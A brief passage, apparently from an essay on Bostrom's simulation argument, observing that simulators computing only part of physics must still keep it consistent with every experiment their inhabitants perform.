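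The makers of Bostrom's ancestor simulations don't face this problem. They can live under the same physics as we do because they compute only a small part of it, but they still have to keep that part consistent with every experiment the inhabitants perform.
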